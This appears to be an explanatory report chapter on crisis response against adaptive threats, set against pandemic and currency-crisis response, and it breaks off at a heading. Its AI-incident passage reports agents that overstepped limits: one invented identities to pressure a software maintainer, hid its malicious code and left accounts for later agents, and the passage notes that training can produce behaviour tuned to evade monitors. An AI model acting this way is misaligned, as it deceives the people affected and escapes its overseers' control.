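# Crisis response against adversaries that adapt: what changes when the threat is not a passive hazard

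## Passive hazards, adversaries and the cases between them

Emergency management means reducing a community's exposure to disasters and coping with those that happen. Governments, hospitals, central banks and companies all do some version of it. Because a crisis leaves little time to think, they plan much of their response in advance. The plans they know best deal with floods, earthquakes, epidemics and failing banks, which do not study the people trying to stop them. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives planners a reason to ask how much of this planning would still work against a threat that can read the plans, probe the defences and change course.

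American civil defence in the Cold War planned around a thinking opponent, preparing for a massive nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The approach that replaced it, and that gave rise to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, covered everything from small storms to war. It was guided by all-hazards planning, which means planning around the functions every emergency needs (shelter, medical care, communications) rather than around each cause. This made a thinking opponent one of many hazards in the plan, no longer its main focus.

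### The cycle and its playbooks

Planners describe the work as a cycle. In preparedness they stock supplies, train staff and agree who is in charge. Detection means noticing that something has begun, through seismometers, laboratory reports or software alarms. In the response they try to limit the harm, and in recovery they restore services, repair damage and revise the plan for next time. (Textbooks often list mitigation, such as stricter building codes, as a stage of its own and count detection as part of the response.)

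A passive hazard is a source of harm whose behaviour does not depend on what responders do or plan. This makes every stage of crisis response easier, in ways that planners can overlook. Publishing an evacuation route does not change a flood's path, and installing seismometers does not change where earthquakes occur. Sandbags work as well the tenth time as the first, and when the water goes down, responders do not have to consider whether the lull is deliberate.

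Much of the preparation consists of playbooks, plans that specify who does what when a stated trigger is met. The pandemic playbook starts with surveillance. Doctors and laboratories report unusual cases, and epidemiologists estimate how severe the disease is and how many people each patient infects (the reproduction number). The outbreak grows while this number stays above one. Health authorities isolate the sick, trace their contacts and, if that is not enough, close schools and limit gatherings, which allows more time to develop vaccines and drugs. They lift the restrictions as cases fall.

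*This time is different?*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026), describes the familiar run-up to financial crises, in which optimism overrides caution, borrowing and complexity build up, and risk moves to places where it is hard to see. When a shock comes, the central bank lends to solvent banks that have good collateral but no cash. Governments guarantee deposits, exchanges may halt trading, and regulators wind up insolvent banks.

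In the cyber playbook, a security team notices an anomaly, works out which machines it affects and isolates them. The team then removes the intruder's software, disables stolen passwords, fixes the weakness that let the intruder in, restores the systems from clean backups and writes up the lessons. Cyber responders assume a human opponent, which the other two professions mostly do not. Their steps still follow a similar order to those of a fire brigade, which finds a fire, contains it and puts it out.

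### Four kinds of hazard and four tests

An earthquake is the clearest example of a passive hazard. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that scientists can estimate how likely earthquakes are from historical records but cannot find signals that show when and where one will strike, so risk managers have concentrated on making buildings and communities sturdier. This works because strengthening buildings does not change when or where earthquakes strike. The risk from a passive hazard can still be hard to calculate. The review gives the example of the river delta east of San Francisco, where some 1,800 km of fragile levees and channels protect an intake for much of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. An earthquake there could let in salt water and stop the supply for nine months, but this has never happened,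 so there is no record from which to calculate the risk.

Influenza adapts through variation and selection, without foresight. A vaccine changes which variants of the virus leave descendants, and after some seasons the vaccine works poorly against the variants that survive.

A bank run is a reflexive hazard, driven by people's expectations, including what they expect from the response. Suppose 100 depositors each have $1 in a bank that holds $30 in cash and $70 in loans, and the loans would fetch only $50 if sold in a hurry. If nobody panics, everyone gets paid. If everyone rushes to withdraw, the first 80 get their money and the last 20 get nothing, so each depositor who expects a rush is right to join it. The response can therefore start a run through a clumsy announcement, or end one at no cost through a guarantee that depositors believe.

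A strategic adversary models the responder, chooses its actions accordingly, and can wait, hide or deceive. Ransomware gangs, criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment, are a standard example. The National Research Council draws the consequence for risk estimates: an intelligent adversary goes where defences are weak and the damage would be great, so the probability of an attack changes as defenders harden targets. (The Council had already recommended, in a 2008 review of the government's bioterrorism risk assessment, techniques for modelling such adaptive behaviour.)

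Four questions help to place a threat. The table gives rough answers for the examples above.

| Test | Earthquake | Influenza | Bank run | Ransomware gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change with what responders do? | No | Yes, over viral generations | Yes, within hours | Yes |
| Does it change with what it expects them to do? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it wait or hide? | No | Only as a by-product, in people without symptoms | It can build up unseen, but nobody is directing it | Yes |
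| Does it learn from failed attempts? | No | Only in that failed variants die out | Somewhat, since depositors remember | Yes |

If a threat does not change in response to countermeasures, past frequencies are a fair guide, and engineers can refine one defence for decades. If it does change but cannot anticipate, hide or learn from failure, responders need to watch for changes and renew the countermeasure, as vaccine makers do. If the people involved act on expectations, an announcement can change their behaviour. It may calm depositors, or it may alert an intruder that a particular way in is about to close. If the threat can wait or hide, a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. If it learns from failure, every blocked attempt reveals something about the defence.

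*Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* offers a related checklist that sorts decision problems by properties such as whether a hazard is detectable, whether it is containable and whether there is a known adversary. It pairs each property with methods, such as early warning for detectable hazards and game theory or deception for adversaries. The list is useful, but its properties are no longer independent when the opponent is strategic, because the opponent can partly choose how detectable and containable the threat is.

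### Red-queen dynamics

The best-known account of what happens when both sides of a conflict keep adapting goes back to "A New Evolutionary Law", a 1973 article by the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected the article, and that Van Valen founded a journal to print it.

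Van Valen had measured how long groups of organisms lasted in the fossil record and plotted the logarithm of the number surviving against age. The lines came out roughly straight. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains why the shape matters: a line that steepened with age would mean that older lineages die out faster, one that flattened would mean that they had become safer, and a straight one means that age makes no difference. In symbols, if $N_0$ lineages start together, the number left after time $t$ is

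$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\mu t},$$

with a constant extinction rate $\mu$, and half of them are gone after $\ln 2/\mu$. At a rate of 0.1 per million years that comes to about seven million years, for a new lineage and an ancient one alike.

Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis to explain why lineages that have been adapting for longer are no better at surviving. A species' environment consists largely of other species, which are adapting too. When one species gains, its neighbours lose, and they change in turn or disappear, so on average none gets ahead. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that Van Valen was writing about extinction, and that population geneticists later turned the idea into a somewhat different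 claim, that fitness stays level between evolving rivals. The later version applies to attack and defence, where each side must keep changing to hold its relative position.

In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) distinguish three forms of contest between coevolving species. In an escalating race, the outcome depends on the difference between two traits, such as a newt's poison and a snake's resistance to it. If both rise by five units, the outcome stays the same, but each side devotes more resources to its trait. In a fluctuating contest, parasites adapt to the most common type of host, so rare types have the advantage while they stay rare. In a chase, the victim can evolve away from its exploiter in many directions, and the exploiter follows. All three have rough counterparts in computer security, where criminals write malicious software for the most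 widely used systems and spammers reword a message as soon as filters recognise it.

Arms races can also stop escalating. Brockhurst and colleagues describe laboratory work on a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a virus that infects it. At first, resistance and infectivity both increased. As resistance became a greater burden, the bacteria were less able to keep increasing it, and different types began to replace one another without further escalation. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is more burdensome, the escalating phase never appeared. This suggests that making an opponent's next step more burdensome may help a defender more than matching the last one, though this is an analogy and the experiment cannot prove it for human conflicts.

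Some biologists doubt that the Red Queen describes much of nature. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, argue that species go unchanged for most of their history because their adaptations are good enough over a wide range of conditions. They enumerated 64 possible games among three species that push one another's traits up or down. All three species kept evolving in a steady direction in only three of the games, and in 53 every species ended up either unchanging or swinging back and forth. They therefore expect fewer than 5% of three-species interactions to fit the Red Queen. That figure is three divided by 64, so it holds only if all 64 games are equally common in nature, which enumerating them cannot show. Their broader point, that perpetual escalation is one outcome among several, does not depend on the percentage.

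The warning against standing still also applies when the opponent has foresight. A fixed defence loses value as attackers adapt to it, and a security team whose tools improve every year may be no safer than before. Beyond that, the analogy weakens. Natural selection adapts a population only to defences it has already met, while a strategist can prepare for one that a government has merely announced. A strategist can also feint, accept a loss now for a larger gain later, or keep its best method in reserve, none of which a virus can do. Nothing guarantees that a planning attacker and a planning defender will keep the rough balance that Van Valen inferred from the fossils.

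Because strategic opponents think ahead, a planner can also deter or mislead them, and sometimes bargain with them, which is impossible with a virus.

### Three threats driven by AI

According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and systemic risks such as labour market upheaval. A crisis planner needs a slightly different division, by who or what is acting: people who use AI as a tool, AI agents that act without instruction, and systems that cause an accident by interacting.

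Misuse is harm that people direct an AI system to cause. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks and that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. The opponent is a person, and usually a strategic one. But a buyer who uses such a tool to send the same attack to ten thousand addresses and never looks at the results is, for any single target, close to a passive hazard. If the tool automatically varies its messages and keeps the versions that get through, the campaign adapts without anyone thinking about the target.

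In an AI control incident, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaches limits set by its operator. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents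 found and used.

By the four tests, this case is close to a strategic adversary. The agent changed course when challenged, prepared for human review in advance, concealed what it had done and looked for another way in after a setback. Yet its goal was to solve a puzzle that AISI had set, and nothing in the report suggests hostility to AISI. The investigators cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI had also opened the internet connection, switched off the developers' safety filters and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that it seemed unsolvable by permitted means. The serious attempts failed, largely because a human reviewer was careful. An agent can therefore behave strategically without malice, and planners can prepare for that behaviour without first establishing its cause.

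AISI's case was one of several. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI models under test attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in the same month. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. Since METR collects only such cases, the count can't be used to estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

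Other control incidents belong nearer the passive end. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it misread an instruction will not resist when an engineer restores the backup. Training can also produce blind adaptation. If developers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it misbehaving, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses, whether or not the model has planned anything.

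Accidents among interacting systems have no culprit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the 2010 "flash crash" as an example involving fairly simple software. Trading algorithms interacted in ways that were hard to predict, which contributed to the stock market briefly losing roughly a trillion dollars in value. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the same episode under network effects and destabilising dynamics, not conflict or collusion. In June 2026, Breeden of the Bank of England warned that autonomous trading agents could amplify market swings if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Such an episode would be reflexive, because each program would sell in response to the others' sales. Someone who understood the pattern could trigger it deliberately, and the planner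 would then face a reflexive hazard set off by a strategic adversary.

Calling an AI agent an adversary can misdirect an investigation even when the description is accurate. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words like "rogue" draw investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the design of its environment and the decisions of managers. AISI's own list of contributing causes partly supports this. The four tests cover only how a threat behaves while responders are dealing with it, so an agent can meet all four while its operator remains fully responsible.

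### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

A sceptical emergency manager might say that this exaggerates the difference between a flood and an enemy. People's responses to floods also change the risk. A new levee encourages building behind it, so the next breach does more damage, and it can raise the water elsewhere by confining the river. The National Research Council concedes that urbanisation and changes in what people build can make historical data on natural hazards less reliable. Meanwhile, many attackers are lazy, poor or predictable. They reuse bought tools and try obvious passwords. Even well-funded attackers have habits. The Council observes that most hostile states follow tactics set out in written doctrine and rehearsed over long periods, which intelligence agencies can often learn. The tactics of terrorist groups are harder to learn.

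Both halves of this are right, and they show that passive hazards and adversaries differ in degree. Water goes over a levee at its lowest point, but an attacker can also choose to strike when no inspectors are there. The feedback in a flood comes mostly through changes in people's exposure over years, and engineers can calculate much of it. With an attacker, the feedback comes from the source of harm itself, which responds deliberately and sometimes within hours. According to the National Research Council, analysts who ignore this response overrate a defence when attackers can switch to another target, and underrate it when the defence would have deterred them. Treating an attacker as a passive hazard is therefore not a cautious simplification.

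A planner therefore needs the tests rather than a label such as "cyber" or "terrorist". The answers to the tests can also go out of date. For example, an attacker who is predictable because careful reconnaissance takes too much effort may stop being predictable once an AI tool can do it with little effort.

It is also a mistake to see an adversary where there is none. In November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession, and many feared that AI or a cyberattack was responsible. Walker (2026) writes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses they exposed might be connected. Saying little in public and restoring systems slowly can make sense while an intruder is still inside the network, but in an ordinary outage these measures only keep people out of their accounts for longer.

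## Judging what transfers from pandemic response

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities faced a virus, SARS-CoV-2, that kept changing as people became immune to it. Although the virus cannot plan ahead, it evaded much of the immunity from vaccines and earlier infections more than once, sometimes within weeks. Planners who want to use pandemic tools against AI-driven threats need to know which of those tools worked only because the virus lacked foresight.

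### From Alpha to Omicron

A virus makes occasional errors when it copies itself inside a cell. Most of these mutations do nothing or harm the virus, but a few let one version spread faster than the others, and its share of infections grows. Which mutations help depends on the people exposed to the virus. The US Food and Drug Administration's briefing document *Selection of the 2026–2027 Formula for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026) describes how the advantage changed during the pandemic. Early variants had an advantage because they spread more easily. As infections and vaccinations accumulated, the advantage passed to variants that existing antibodies blocked less well, which is known as immune escape.

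Alpha belongs to the early period. *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark* dates its first detection in the UK to September 2020 and the European warning about it to 14 December. Between those dates, it gained ground throughout England's November lockdown. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) estimated that its daily growth rate was 0.104 higher than that of the lineage it displaced. Assuming 5.5 days between one infection and the next, each Alpha case infected about 77% more people than a case of the older lineage, since $e^{0.104 \times 5.5} \approx 1.77$. Their other methods gave figures from 43% to 90%. Of the five possible explanations they fitted to data on deaths, hospital admissions and test results, easier transmission fitted best and immune escape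 fitted poorly. By late March 2021, Alpha made up roughly 95% of new infections in England.

Delta then displaced the other major variants in most of the world, and by June 2021 it dominated two of South Africa's provinces, according to *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron*. It did so with little immune escape. In *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution*, Youssef, Gurev and colleagues (2025) measured how well blood serum from people with various histories of infection and vaccination blocked each variant. The serum was 1.5 times weaker against Alpha than against an early strain, 1.7 times weaker against Delta and 4.8 times weaker against Beta. Beta drove South Africa's second wave, but Delta drove the third, because a variant's success also depends on how well it spreads, and Delta spread better than Beta.

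Omicron arrived in a population that already had a good deal of immunity. A survey in late 2021 found antibodies in over 70% of people in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. In *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*, Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022) estimated its growth advantage over Delta there at 0.24 a day, or a factor of 5.4 every week. Early samples may have exaggerated this advantage. They argue that partial immune escape was a major cause, though they could not rule out a change in transmissibility as well. Omicron belonged to an older branch of the virus, rather than descending from Delta as some scientists had expected of the next major variant. It carried more than 30 mutations in the spike, the surface protein that most vaccines imitate.

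*SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* tests the idea that immunity drives these replacements. Its model estimates how many people each variant could still infect, compared with its rivals, and uses this to predict when the variant should begin to rise or fall relative to them. The predictions matched the record for a series of variants from spring 2022 to autumn 2023.

### A forecast worked through

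If a variant makes up a share $p$ of cases, its odds are $p/(1-p)$. When its daily growth rate exceeds its rival's by a constant $s$, the odds grow exponentially:

$$\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \frac{p(0)}{1-p(0)}\,e^{st}.$$

*Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* gives the general version, for many variants and changing growth rates. When a variant makes up 1% of cases, its odds are 1 to 99, and at 50% they are 1 to 1, so the odds have to grow 99-fold. With $s = 0.1$, close to Alpha's figure, this takes $\ln 99 / 0.1$, or about 46 days, and going from 50% to 99% takes another 46. With Omicron's 0.24, each stage takes about 19 days.

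The calculation can give warning while total cases are still falling. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases a day, 990 of the old variant and 10 of the new one. The old variant is shrinking at a rate of 0.03 a day and the new one is growing at 0.07. After 30 days the total is down to about 480, which looks like success. After 60 days it is back up to about 830 and climbing. The new variant's share rises throughout, from 1% at the start to 17% on day 30 and 80% on day 60, and sequencing a sample of cases would reveal the rise.

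Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) tested such forecasts in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*. They reconstructed the data that eight countries had on various dates in 2022 and used it to forecast 30 days ahead. Where sequencing was plentiful, the simplest model had a median error of about 0.6 percentage points but a mean error of about 6, because most forecasts were nearly exact and a few were far off. Estimates of a variant's advantage fluctuated in its first one to three weeks and then settled. About 1,000 sequences a week were enough for accurate forecasts.

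*Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) reports more modest results from an American project that collects competing forecasts. Most models in the 2024–25 season did no better than a baseline that pooled the whole country's sequences, and accuracy was again poorest early in a variant's rise. In February 2025 the newest data suggested that one variant's share had jumped from under 25% to 50% in a week, but sequences that arrived later showed a gradual rise. A variant's current share predicts its future share only once there is a share to measure. The organisers do not ask for forecasts of unnamed variants, because their emergence is too random.

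### What the virus could not do

All this depends on the fact that a virus cannot keep an ability in reserve. A variant that can spread well does so immediately, in whoever is nearest. The closest thing to an exception is BA.3.2, a very unusual variant that laboratories first identified in South Africa in November 2024. It spread little for almost a year, then reached about 30% of cases in some European countries, but it has not displaced competing variants. In a computer network, an intruder with that record would look like it had been waiting deliberately. The FDA's explanation is that BA.3.2 escapes antibodies well but binds to human cells and infects them less well than its competitors.

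A virus also cannot fake a decline. In the worked example, falling totals could mislead an official, but nobody had manipulated the sample. A government can publish its vaccination plan, including which age groups will wait longest, without the virus targeting those groups in advance. Outbreaks do hit hospitals because sick people gather there, but a virus cannot time an outbreak for a week when a hospital is short of nurses.

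### Blind search against the vaccine timetable

A virus can be a strong opponent even though it cannot plan. Botswana's first Omicron samples date from 11 November 2021. South African scientists had sequences of the new variant on 19 November, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it a variant of concern on 26 November. The scientists and the WHO had moved about as fast as anyone could ask, but by 16 December the variant had been found in 87 countries. South Africa's daily cases rose from 305 to 37,875 in about a month, according to *SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron variant*.

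Vaccines take longer to change. On 28 May 2026 an advisory committee recommended a variant called XFG as the target for the next American vaccines, and the regulator adopted the choice (FDA, *COVID-19 Vaccines (2026-2027 Formula) for Use in the United States*, 2026). Williams (2026), in *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines targeting XFG ‘Stratus’ variant*, reported the approvals on 28 August. Those 92 days are just long enough for a variant with an advantage of 0.1 a day to go from 1% to 99% of cases. At Omicron's rate it would take 38. The 92 days also exclude the time between approval and injection, and this was a routine update for a strain that manufacturers had already said they were ready to produce. By the time the committee met, XFG had replaced the previous year's target, LP.8.1, as the dominant variant.

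An outdated vaccine still does some good, because related variants share many of the features that antibodies recognise. Viral evolution is a blind search that mostly modifies what is already there. Among American veterans, the LP.8.1 vaccine cut emergency and urgent-care visits for COVID-19 by 57% about four weeks after vaccination, in a season when LP.8.1 was no longer the leading variant. A vaccine against BA.3.2, a more distant relative, would be a hedge, but according to slides from the FDA (2026) it may give weaker responses to the variants that most people are catching. Experts made different choices that month. The WHO's advisers, who meet about every six months according to slides from the WHO (2026), stayed with LP.8.1 while accepting XFG as an alternative.

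### Predicting escape

Manufacturers would gain time if they knew which mutations were coming. Deep mutational scanning, a laboratory method, measures how many single mutations each affect a viral protein, including how well antibodies still bind to it. Predicting which mutations will escape antibodies this way requires antibodies from people already exposed to the virus or a vaccine, so the method cannot help at the very start of a pandemic.

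The computer model EVEscape does not need them. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, trained it on sequences from before 2020. For each mutation, it multiplies three estimated probabilities: that the virus still works, that antibodies can reach the altered site, and that the change disrupts their binding. Of the top tenth of its predictions for the part of the spike that attaches to human cells, half had appeared in the pandemic by May 2023. The figure was 46% for the best laboratory scans, from 17 months into the pandemic, and 32% for scans from seven months earlier.

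The 50% figure is less useful to a planner than it sounds, because only 3% of the predicted mutations had appeared by December 2020. EVEscape ranks candidate mutations but doesn't predict when they will appear. It also scores mutations one at a time, while a variant's success depends on its full combination of mutations and on the immunity people already have. As BA.3.2 shows, a variant's ability to escape immunity can be a poor guide to how well it spreads.

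Later work has improved the hit rate. Youssef and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted a prediction as correct only if it turned up in more than 1,000 sequences. The pre-pandemic version of EVEscape scored 33% and a version updated to July 2022 scored about 40%, compared with about 15% for a collection of 20 laboratory studies. In *Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees*, Specht, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model called antiGen on the virus's reconstructed family tree. With data up to January 2021, antiGen identified 5 to 8 percentage points more of the new mutations that later became common than EVEscape did, once they allowed for how easily each mutation arises. Without that allowance, a much simpler statistical model did best. Both antiGen and the simpler model had a year of pandemic data that EVEscape lacked.

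Manufacturers have started to use such forecasts. *Predictive modeling of immune escape and antigenic grouping of SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Nasir, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helps the vaccine maker Moderna begin work, at its own risk, before the official choice of strain. Starting early could recover part of the 92 days.

Thadani and colleagues put their updated scores on a public website. Publication does not make the forecasts less accurate, because the virus cannot read them. But a criminal or an AI agent with web access could look up a similar ranking of likely attacks and choose one ranked as unlikely.

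### The tools against an opponent with foresight

Some AI-driven threats, like the virus, adapt without planning. Against a phishing tool that adapts by trial and error, a security team can sample incoming mail, measure a new message's share of it, and forecast the rise in that share in much the same way as the Alpha variant's. Red-queen dynamics also apply, so the filters will need regular updates. The pandemic methods need more changes when the opponent can plan.

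Forecasting is the first part of surveillance to fail against an adversary that plans. A planner can keep a new method at 1% of its activity, or at zero, and then switch everything over in one night, whereas a variant with Alpha's advantage would need 46 days to grow from 1% to half. Laboratories tracking COVID-19 were also lucky. A deletion in Alpha, and later in Omicron, caused a widely used test to miss one of its target genes, so laboratories could follow both variants through ordinary test results. An opponent who knew how the test worked would have removed that marker. Sampling is still worthwhile if responders choose systems at random, keep their choices secret and include systems that seem healthy, though they will spend many hours on machines with nothing wrong with them.

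Isolation transfers better, because a computer with no connections cannot attack other machines over the network, whoever controls it. But while contact tracers can assume that a virus went only where its hosts went, an intruder chooses its own routes and may have prepared a second foothold before anyone found the first. For example, stopping the AISI agent that left accounts and instructions for later agents would not have removed what it left. Isolating machines one at a time, as a clinic isolates patients, also alerts an intruder that it has been detected. Cutting every suspect connection at once avoids this but interrupts far more legitimate work.

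The case for reopening in stages comes partly from projections like those of Davies and colleagues, in which stricter measures in January 2021 led to a larger rebound when they ended in March, especially in regions that had been less affected until then. If officials lift one restriction and wait, any extra infections show up after a fairly predictable delay, so a month without a rise is evidence that the step was safe. A strategic opponent can stay quiet through every step and act after the last. Small, reversible steps still limit the damage it can do along the way. But before each step, responders need a positive reason for confidence, such as having found and closed the opponent's way in, and systems will stay restricted for longer while they look.

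Announcing a defence in advance, as regulators do when they name the target strain for a vaccine update months ahead, could give a planning opponent time to prepare a different attack. Quick updates are still valuable, as are defences that do not depend on guessing the next attack, such as limits on what any one account can do. If an opponent responds with a method built to defeat a defence that nobody has installed yet, the timing suggests foresight.

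Each sign of failure in the table also has an innocent explanation, which responders should check first.

| Tool | Sign that an opponent is planning around it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A new method goes from nothing to most of the activity at once, or surprise checks find more than scheduled ones | Late or patchy data, as in February 2025 |
| Isolation | Activity starts up elsewhere soon after a disconnection, with no known link to the first site | Responders missed an ordinary connection |
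| Staged reopening | Every step passes quietly, and trouble starts after the last one or when monitoring stops | Delayed effects of an earlier step |
| Vaccine-style updates | Ways round a new defence appear after its announcement and before its use | The method was already circulating unnoticed |

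## Judging what transfers from financial crisis response

Unlike a virus, currency speculators can read a government's plans. When a government promises to hold its exchange rate, they estimate how long it can afford to and bet accordingly, which makes the promise more expensive to keep. A speculative attack, like a bank run, is therefore a reflexive hazard, somewhere between an epidemic and a deliberate enemy. Speculators predict the government's actions, as an enemy would, but most of them only want to make money, and they lose interest once an attack is no longer profitable.

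The usual target is a peg, a government's commitment to exchange its currency at a fixed rate. When people sell the currency, the central bank buys it with its reserves of foreign money to keep the rate steady.

### Why a peg falls before the reserves run out

Paul Krugman described the standard case in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979). Reserves decline gradually. Then, generally well before they would otherwise have run out, a sudden attack exhausts them and the peg collapses.

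*Currency Crisis Models* (Danielsson, 2013) sets out a simplified version of the mechanism. A government runs a deficit and prints money to cover it. People do not want to hold the extra money at the fixed rate, so they exchange it for foreign currency and the reserves shrink. The shadow rate, the rate at which the currency would trade without the peg, weakens as the printed money accumulates. While the shadow rate is still stronger than the peg, anyone who bought up the reserves would lose money. If speculators waited until it was weaker than the peg, the currency would drop suddenly on the day of the collapse, and anyone who had bought foreign currency the day before would make a certain profit. Each speculator would therefore try to buy before the others, which brings the attack forward to the moment when the two rates are equal.

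Some reserves are still left at that moment. After the collapse the currency will lose value steadily, so interest rates will rise and people will want to hold less of it. They get rid of the unwanted money all at once, and this is the attack. Rearranged, Danielsson's formula for its date is

$$T = \frac{R_0}{\mu} - \alpha,$$

where $R_0$ is the initial reserves, $\mu$ is the amount that drains away each month, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the demand for money falls when interest rates rise. With reserves of 60, a drain of 2 a month and an $\alpha$ of 6 months, an official who extended the line on a chart would expect the reserves to last 30 months. The attack comes in month 24 and takes the last 12 units in a day.

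The model assumes that speculators foresee all this perfectly, which real speculators do not. In the model, they can work out when the government's defence will end because it keeps printing money whatever they do. A planner who projects how long any visible stock, such as cash or spare servers, will last could make the same mistake as the official if other people gain by getting to it first.

### Attacks that succeed because people expect them

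In Krugman's model, the government was going to lose its peg sooner or later. Obstfeld (1986), in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, argued that even a peg the government could have kept permanently may break if people expect it to. A small game associated with Obstfeld's *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995) shows how this can happen.

Two traders each hold 6 units of the local currency. Each can sell all of it to the central bank for foreign currency, at a cost of 1, or do nothing and get 0. If the sales exhaust the reserves, the government devalues, and foreign currency becomes worth 50% more in local money. The table gives the profit of a trader who sells.

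| Reserves | If only this trader sells | If both sell | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | −1 each | The peg holds |
| 10 | −1 | +1.5 each | Either outcome is possible |
| 6 | +2 | +0.5 each | The peg falls |

With reserves of 20, the traders cannot break the peg because they hold only 12 between them. Anyone who sells loses the cost of selling, so neither does. With reserves of 6, one trader can break the peg alone. A trader who sells alone gets 6 units of foreign currency, which are worth 9 once the peg breaks, and gains 2 after paying the selling cost of 1. If both sell, each gets 3 units and gains 0.5 after the same cost. Selling beats doing nothing whatever the other trader does, so both sell and the peg falls.

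With reserves of 10, a trader who sells alone uses up only 6 and loses 1. If both sell, each gets 5 units and gains 1.5 (2.5 less 1). Each trader should therefore do what the other does. The peg can survive or fall with the same reserves and government policy, depending only on what the traders expect of each other. Chamley (2012) describes this as a stag hunt, in which the hunters gain only if they cooperate.

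The game treats reserves as a fixed limit, but governments can borrow more and raise interest rates to attract buyers for their currency. They usually stop defending it because they are no longer willing to continue. Obstfeld's *The Logic of Currency Crises* describes the resulting feedback loop, in which speculators guess how the government will respond, its response depends on its economic and political position, and the speculators' expectations affect that position through prices.

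Danielsson's slides include a formula for this. If the currency is overvalued by $g$ and people expect it to fall by $x$, the government's loss from holding the peg is $(\psi g + \eta x)^2$, where $\psi$ and $\eta$ are the weights it puts on overvaluation and on the high interest rates it needs when people expect a fall. Suppose $g$ is 4, $\psi$ is 1, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the loss from giving up the peg is 25. If nobody expects a devaluation, the loss from holding the peg is 16, so the government keeps it, as people expected. If everybody expects a fall of 4, the loss from holding the peg is 36, so the government gives it up, again as people expected.

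### Sterling in September 1992

In 1992 Britain belonged to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members kept their currencies within agreed bands, in effect against the German mark. Germany had raised interest rates to contain inflation after reunification, so the other members had to keep theirs high too. Britain was in a recession, with unemployment above 10%. Feenstra and Taylor explain in their economics textbook that speculators attacked the pound because Britain's commitment to the mechanism was conditional. The speculators knew that high interest rates would tempt the government to leave, so they bet that it would.

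On the morning of 16 September, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. The selling continued, the second rise never took effect, and sterling left the mechanism that evening. According to Danielsson, Britain eventually lost £3.3 billion. George Soros's fund reportedly made about $1 billion. Italy's lira followed sterling out, and in August 1993 the remaining members widened most of the bands from 2.25% to 15% on either side, which was close to letting the currencies float.

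A higher interest rate normally makes selling a currency more expensive. In a recession it also gives a government more reason to abandon its currency peg, so traders could take the announcement of a 15% rate as a sign that the peg would soon end. This fits Obstfeld's account, but expectations were not the only cause. Danielsson notes that speculators attacked the weakest economies first, and that attacks mostly come after conditions have deteriorated. But by most accounts the mechanism had been vulnerable for at least two years, so weakness alone does not explain why the attack came in September 1992.

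### Private doubts and a visible leader

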